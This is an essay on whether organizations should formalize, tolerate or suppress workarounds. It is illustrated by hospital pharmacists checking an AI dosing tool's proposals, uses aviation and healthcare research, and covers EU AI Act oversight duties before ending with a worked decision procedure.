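In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues looked for both models in a Dutch air force squadron. They interviewed 12 of its 55 members and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, usually because following a rule got in the way of productivity. Members had an informal routine for 22 of these. Twelve routines broke a rule or guideline, and the squadron hid seven of those from outsiders. One of the 22 routines had been tested for new risks and members had shared one with other units, but the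 organization had written none into its rules.

Some of these routines would have been easy to share. Members had to carry certain rules and procedures during training, mostly as separate files on a tablet, and finding the right one took time. Someone made a single file with shortcuts to all of them. This broke no rule and seems to have made the work quicker and safer, but it remained informal.

The researchers chose this squadron because they expected it to be good at such routines, and they rated the benefits themselves from members' accounts. The study is therefore weak evidence that informal routines help. Its finding that the air force learned very little from the routines doesn't depend on those ratings.

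In their companion paper, Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both models and centres on monitoring and adapting the rules. The people who have to follow a rule help write it and keep discussing it with their supervisors. Under this approach, any decision to formalize, tolerate or suppress a workaround is provisional.

### Formalizing

An informal check usually depends on one person. If only one pharmacist recalculates the doses an AI tool recommends, her patients lose the check when she goes on holiday, and her colleagues' patients never have it. If the hospital writes the check into its procedure, it can train every pharmacist to do it and notice when someone stops. The pharmacist would also have clearer authority to hold a dose when her answer differs from the tool's.

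Beerepoot and van de Weerd rate adopting a workaround as less work for management than preventing it, because staff already use it and see its value. This is probably too optimistic when the workaround is a check. If a calculation takes three minutes and there are 40 kidney patients a day, the hospital has to find two hours of a pharmacist's time every day.

Without that time, the check is likely to become a ritual. The Dutch ward's second check was a formal requirement, and a nurse there said that if someone had to walk along for every pill, "we won't be able to do our jobs". A pharmacist who recalculates because she distrusts the tool is looking for an error, but if a form requires the recalculation, she may do it only to fill in the form.

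A required check can still catch more errors overall, even if it becomes a ritual. Suppose ten pharmacists each face ten wrong doses a month among their kidney patients, and only one of them recalculates doses, catching eight of her ten errors. The hospital then requires everyone to recalculate, and the catch rate falls to 20% for all ten, including her. The ten pharmacists now catch 20 errors a month instead of eight, although her own patients are worse off. The total would fall only if the catch rate dropped below 8%.

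The gain disappears if other people become less careful. If nurses had been catching 15 of the remaining errors and stopped looking because the pharmacists now recalculate everything, the total number caught would fall from 23 to 20. A hospital that formalizes a check should therefore monitor the other checks around it and plant a few known errors to test whether people still catch them.

A more serious danger is that managers will formalize a bypass and so make a gradual decline in safety standards official. Vaughan found that NASA's staff followed their procedures, which had come to accept O-ring damage. But changing a rule to fit what people do isn't always a mistake. Before Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default, it measured how many dangerous commands each caught. Managers should have similar evidence before they formalize a practice.

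### Tolerating

Some useful workarounds would be hard to write down. *How Operators Can Create Safety in an Uncertain World* (Burnell, Laursen and Waites, 2022) describes an air traffic control system that calculates each flight's profile from its aircraft type and shows the flight only to the sectors it is expected to affect. Occasionally an aircraft performs differently, and the system doesn't show it to a controller who needs to see it. Controllers learn which aircraft types this happens with. For those flights, they enter a flight level by hand, which sends the flight's details to the next sector, and then contact the controller there.

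The informal check takes seconds. A rule would have to specify which aircraft and conditions it covers, and someone would have to revise it whenever the software changed. Controllers would probably be slower if they had to consult it. If managers leave the practice alone, controllers keep exercising judgment, which they will need when something happens that no rule covers.

Burnell and colleagues wrote for associations of pilots and controllers, whose members have an interest in keeping their discretion. Their example also shows a drawback of tolerating workarounds. They say these workarounds "go almost unnoticed", so the system's designers have little reason to fix the display.

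van Offenbeek, in *Digital workarounds compliance with the technology or with organizational policy*, suggests a limit. Where unusual cases are the daily norm, an organization can tolerate workarounds that depart from the software as long as they conform to its policies. By this test the hospital could tolerate the hand calculation, which serves its policy of verifying doses, but not the unread signature.

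*Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) explains why tolerated violations are also common. It defines violations as deliberate deviations from standard procedure. Violations may be a sign of a safe system, because people can only violate constraints that exist, and in extremely safe systems they may become more frequent than errors. Because violations improve performance and make work more satisfying, and most have little effect on safety, superiors often tolerate or even encourage them.

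But a tolerated violation can change. Amalberti and colleagues used Rasmussen's idea of migration toward the boundary to develop a three-phase model of how deviance arises, stabilizes, and then either recedes or causes harm. They conclude that managers can't eliminate violations but can manage them with different remedies at each phase, including relaxing constraints, strengthening control by colleagues, and restraining dangerous individuals.

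The pharmacist who signs proposals unread already has an established habit, and the ward's manager, who gets the doses on time, doesn't ask about it. The pharmacist might go back to reading proposals after hearing of a serious error, or he might start signing chemotherapy doses unread too. The hospital could have relaxed the reading rule at the start if nobody could follow it. Now his colleagues are well placed to object if he takes the habit further than they do. If he signs chemotherapy doses unread despite their objections, managers should stop him.

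*The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) tracked ten workarounds in health care over time. Some stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, and a workaround could switch from one pattern to another. A manager who tolerates a workaround without looking at it again won't know which pattern it is following.

Tolerance can also be unfair to staff. If a patient dies, the hospital can blame the pharmacist for breaking a rule that his manager had watched him break for a year. The Australian nurses feared something similar. The hospital could also blame the pharmacist who recalculates if a patient comes to harm while she holds a dose that turns out to be right. Managers can reduce this risk by putting their tolerance in writing, with its limits and an end date, and a manager who won't sign such a note probably shouldn't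 tolerate the practice.

### Suppressing

A hospital that has tested its dosing tool with a full reading by a pharmacist knows roughly how safe that combination is. If every pharmacist privately varies the procedure, the test no longer reflects what happens to patients. Suppressing the variations restores a known baseline and makes later changes easier to evaluate.

This argument is strongest for rules that people can keep. Kœnig, Vandangeon-Derumez and colleagues contrast speed limits with stop signs in *Compliance with basic rules*. Drivers and police treat a speed limit as approximate, and exceeding it by a few kilometres an hour adds little risk. A stop sign can't be treated as approximate, and stopping prevents accidents. Kœnig and colleagues call a rule "basic" if people agree on its terms, it works, a competent person can follow it without further guidance, and it is largely independent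 of other rules. After studying three activities at a French hospital, they recommend managing breaches of basic rules with training and better working conditions as well as discipline.

The requirement to read every proposal may not be a basic rule. It is clear, but if a tired pharmacist catches only 15% of the errors, as in the earlier example, strict enforcement would increase reading without improving safety much. A rule against recording a check that one hasn't done is a better candidate, because it needs no interpretation and breaking it misleads everyone else about what was checked. A hospital could enforce that rule strictly while still working out how pharmacists should check doses.

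Another argument for suppression is that violations spread. In *'Broken hospital windows'*, Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018) discuss whether visible disorder encourages further violations in hospitals, as some criminologists think it does in neighbourhoods. They treat the question as open and suggest that health care may need studies of it. The workarounds that van der Waal and colleagues tracked are evidence against this kind of spread, because workers seemed to adopt them when they needed them, not because a colleague had discovered them. If that is usual, punishing one pharmacist will do little to deter others who have the same queue.

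Suppression may also hide a practice instead of ending it. The Dutch squadron hid more than half of the routines that broke a rule. Managers who ban a workaround and then stop hearing about it can't tell whether people have stopped using it. The tool's log may help them find out. A pharmacist who signs 200 proposals in four minutes has spent just over a second on each, so he hasn't read them. But once he learns that managers look at the times, he may wait before clicking and still not read the proposals.

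Banning an informal check may remove the only check that worked, and may also deprive people of practice they need. Burnell and colleagues report that some airlines require pilots to use auto-thrust, which controls engine power automatically, at all times unless it fails. These airlines accept that pilots will be out of practice when it fails, in return for fewer mistakes on ordinary flights. A hospital that banned hand calculations to save time would be making a similar trade-off, and should do so knowingly.

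The usual reply is that managers can suppress one practice without suppressing all discretion, and can provide a substitute first. This seems right, but it requires them to find out what purpose the practice served before they stop it.

### Protecting people who report

They can find that out only if people tell them. Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for an organization that doesn't punish honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless conduct. *Tools for the investigation of adverse events*, a review of research, says that institutions with a positive culture distinguish between human error, negligence, violation and recklessness. It also warns that rule-bending becomes a habit where institutions tolerate it, and that many professionals no longer see it as intentional.

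Workarounds don't fit this scheme well because they are deliberate. A policy that protects only honest mistakes does not protect a pharmacist who admits that he chose not to read, even if he had no bad motive. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a paper on community pharmacies, notes that people sometimes violate procedures with explicitly good intentions.

A hospital therefore has to make a more specific promise. It could promise not to discipline anyone for a workaround they disclose before it comes to light another way, as long as they used it to get the work done. The promise would cover what they had done up to the time they disclosed it. It wouldn't cover someone who kept using the workaround after being told to stop, or who knowingly put a patient in serious danger.

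Some managers will object that this makes rules look optional, and it might if people expected to be forgiven repeatedly, so the promise should cover only past conduct. Airlines already make a broader promise when they let observers record what crews do and punish nobody for it. But the hospital can't promise immunity from a court or a professional regulator, and it should say so before anyone relies on its promise.

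Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend a debrief after each departure from procedure, in which the operator explains the decision to peers and supervisors and they discuss its results and risks. This would suit rare departures, such as holding an urgent dose, but a weekly summary would be more realistic for something a pharmacist does 40 times a day. Beerepoot and van de Weerd argue that managers should be allowed to admit that they will tolerate some workarounds, since they can't fix everything at once.

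### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act will limit these choices for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It places duties on providers, which develop the systems, and on deployers, the organizations that use them.

They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until December 2, 2027. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until August 2, 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a dosing tool that counts as one would probably have the later deadline. A coding agent that writes ordinary business software is probably not high-risk.

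The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its wording before the July amendment, requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 14 concerns the design of that oversight. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The provider identifies some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

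The articles don't mention workarounds, and no court can have applied these duties yet, but the duties seem to apply differently to an added check and a bypass. If the dosing tool's instructions require a pharmacist to review each dose, a pharmacist who signs without reading departs from the instructions and provides no oversight. The duty falls on the hospital rather than the pharmacist, and a hospital that knew about the habit and did nothing would find it hard to show that it had taken appropriate measures.

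The hand calculation is much easier to defend. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so they can add a calculation as long as the required review still takes place. Other added checks, such as pasting a patient's record into a private chatbot for a second opinion, may breach data protection law, which already applies.

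The third pharmacist, who read closely only the odd-looking doses, is a harder case. At first her habit caught more errors than the required reading, but Article 26 contains no exception for departures that work better than the instructions. To formalize her habit, the hospital would have to show the provider its evidence and ask for different instructions.

The Act does anticipate that following the instructions may be dangerous. A deployer with reason to think so must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Slater and colleagues would give more discretion to a technician who can see that compliance has become hazardous. This duty may also discourage record-keeping, because a log of the pharmacist's corrections might give the hospital reason to suspend a tool that managers want to keep using. Not every wrong dose would meet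 the Act's definition of a risk, but the hospital can't judge which ones do without the log.

Deployers will also have to prove that their oversight is real. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says the evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It says an organizational chart isn't enough. Sign-offs by a reviewer who hasn't read the material would provide little of this evidence beyond the reviewer's name. The German technology association VDE expected the Commission to publish guidelines in 2026 on how some of the deployers' duties apply in practice.

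### A decision procedure

Managers should begin by promising protection to the people they are about to question, since the rest depends on honest answers. They can then take five steps:

1. *Find the need behind the workaround.* Ask what would go wrong if people followed the procedure exactly, and watch them work.
2. *Repair the tool or the rule if possible.* The US Air Force's simplified checklists are an example. Keep any useful check in place until the repair has passed a test.
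3. *If a repair is impossible or slow, choose a response using the criteria for adaptation and drift.* Formalize a check that catches errors other checks miss, if colleagues could do it in the time available. Tolerate a practice that depends on judgment nobody can write down, provided mistakes would show quickly and do little harm. Suppress one that removes an effective independent check where harm would be severe and slow to appear, or that creates a false record.
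4. *Name an owner.* This person needs the authority to change the decision and the time to follow it up.
5. *Set a review date.* The review should take place on a fixed date or at the tool's next update, whichever comes first.

Beerepoot and van de Weerd use a similar cycle of deciding, monitoring and re-evaluating, and their two team leads found it useful. Nobody has tested whether such a procedure makes patients safer.

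The pharmacist says she recalculates doses for kidney patients by hand because the tool sometimes uses an outdated patient weight. The tool's maker confirms the fault and expects to fix it in four months. Meanwhile, the hospital plants 20 wrong doses among the tool's proposals that she reviews and 20 among those reviewed by pharmacists who only read them. She catches 16 and they catch three. With so few cases, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and theirs from about 3% to 38%, but the ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

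The hospital formalizes the calculation for kidney patients until the fix arrives, and adds two hours a day to the pharmacy's staffing. Under the new procedure, pharmacists must take the weight from the patient's chart and calculate the dose before looking at the tool's. The chief pharmacist is responsible for the decision and reports every disagreement to the tool's maker.

When the update comes, the hospital plants errors again, including some of a kind the old version didn't make. If the weight errors are gone and the calculation now finds almost nothing, the hospital can limit it to a sample of patients. That would free most of the two hours and still give the pharmacists some practice.

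Her colleague, who signs proposals without reading them, says he has 200 a week and four hours for them. A proper reading takes three minutes, so 200 would take ten hours. Nobody with his workload could follow the rule, and punishing him would not change that.

He can read 80 proposals in four hours. The hospital would like him to read the 70 riskiest, judged by the drug and the patient, and ten chosen at random from the other 130. The random sample is the only way to learn how often the unread doses are wrong. At ten a week, he would need 30 weeks to read 300, and even if he found no errors in them, the upper bound on that error rate would still be about 1%.

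But the tool's instructions require a pharmacist to review every dose. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital couldn't adopt this plan unless the provider changed the instructions, and it would be unwise to adopt it now on untested figures. Until the provider agrees, the hospital has to find the other six hours or use the tool for fewer patients.

From Monday, he signs only for doses he has read, and the rest wait for someone who has time. The queue will grow, and managers will see for the first time how much work the procedure requires. He faces no discipline for the signatures he has disclosed, but the hospital would be justified in disciplining him if he gets the six hours and still signs without reading.
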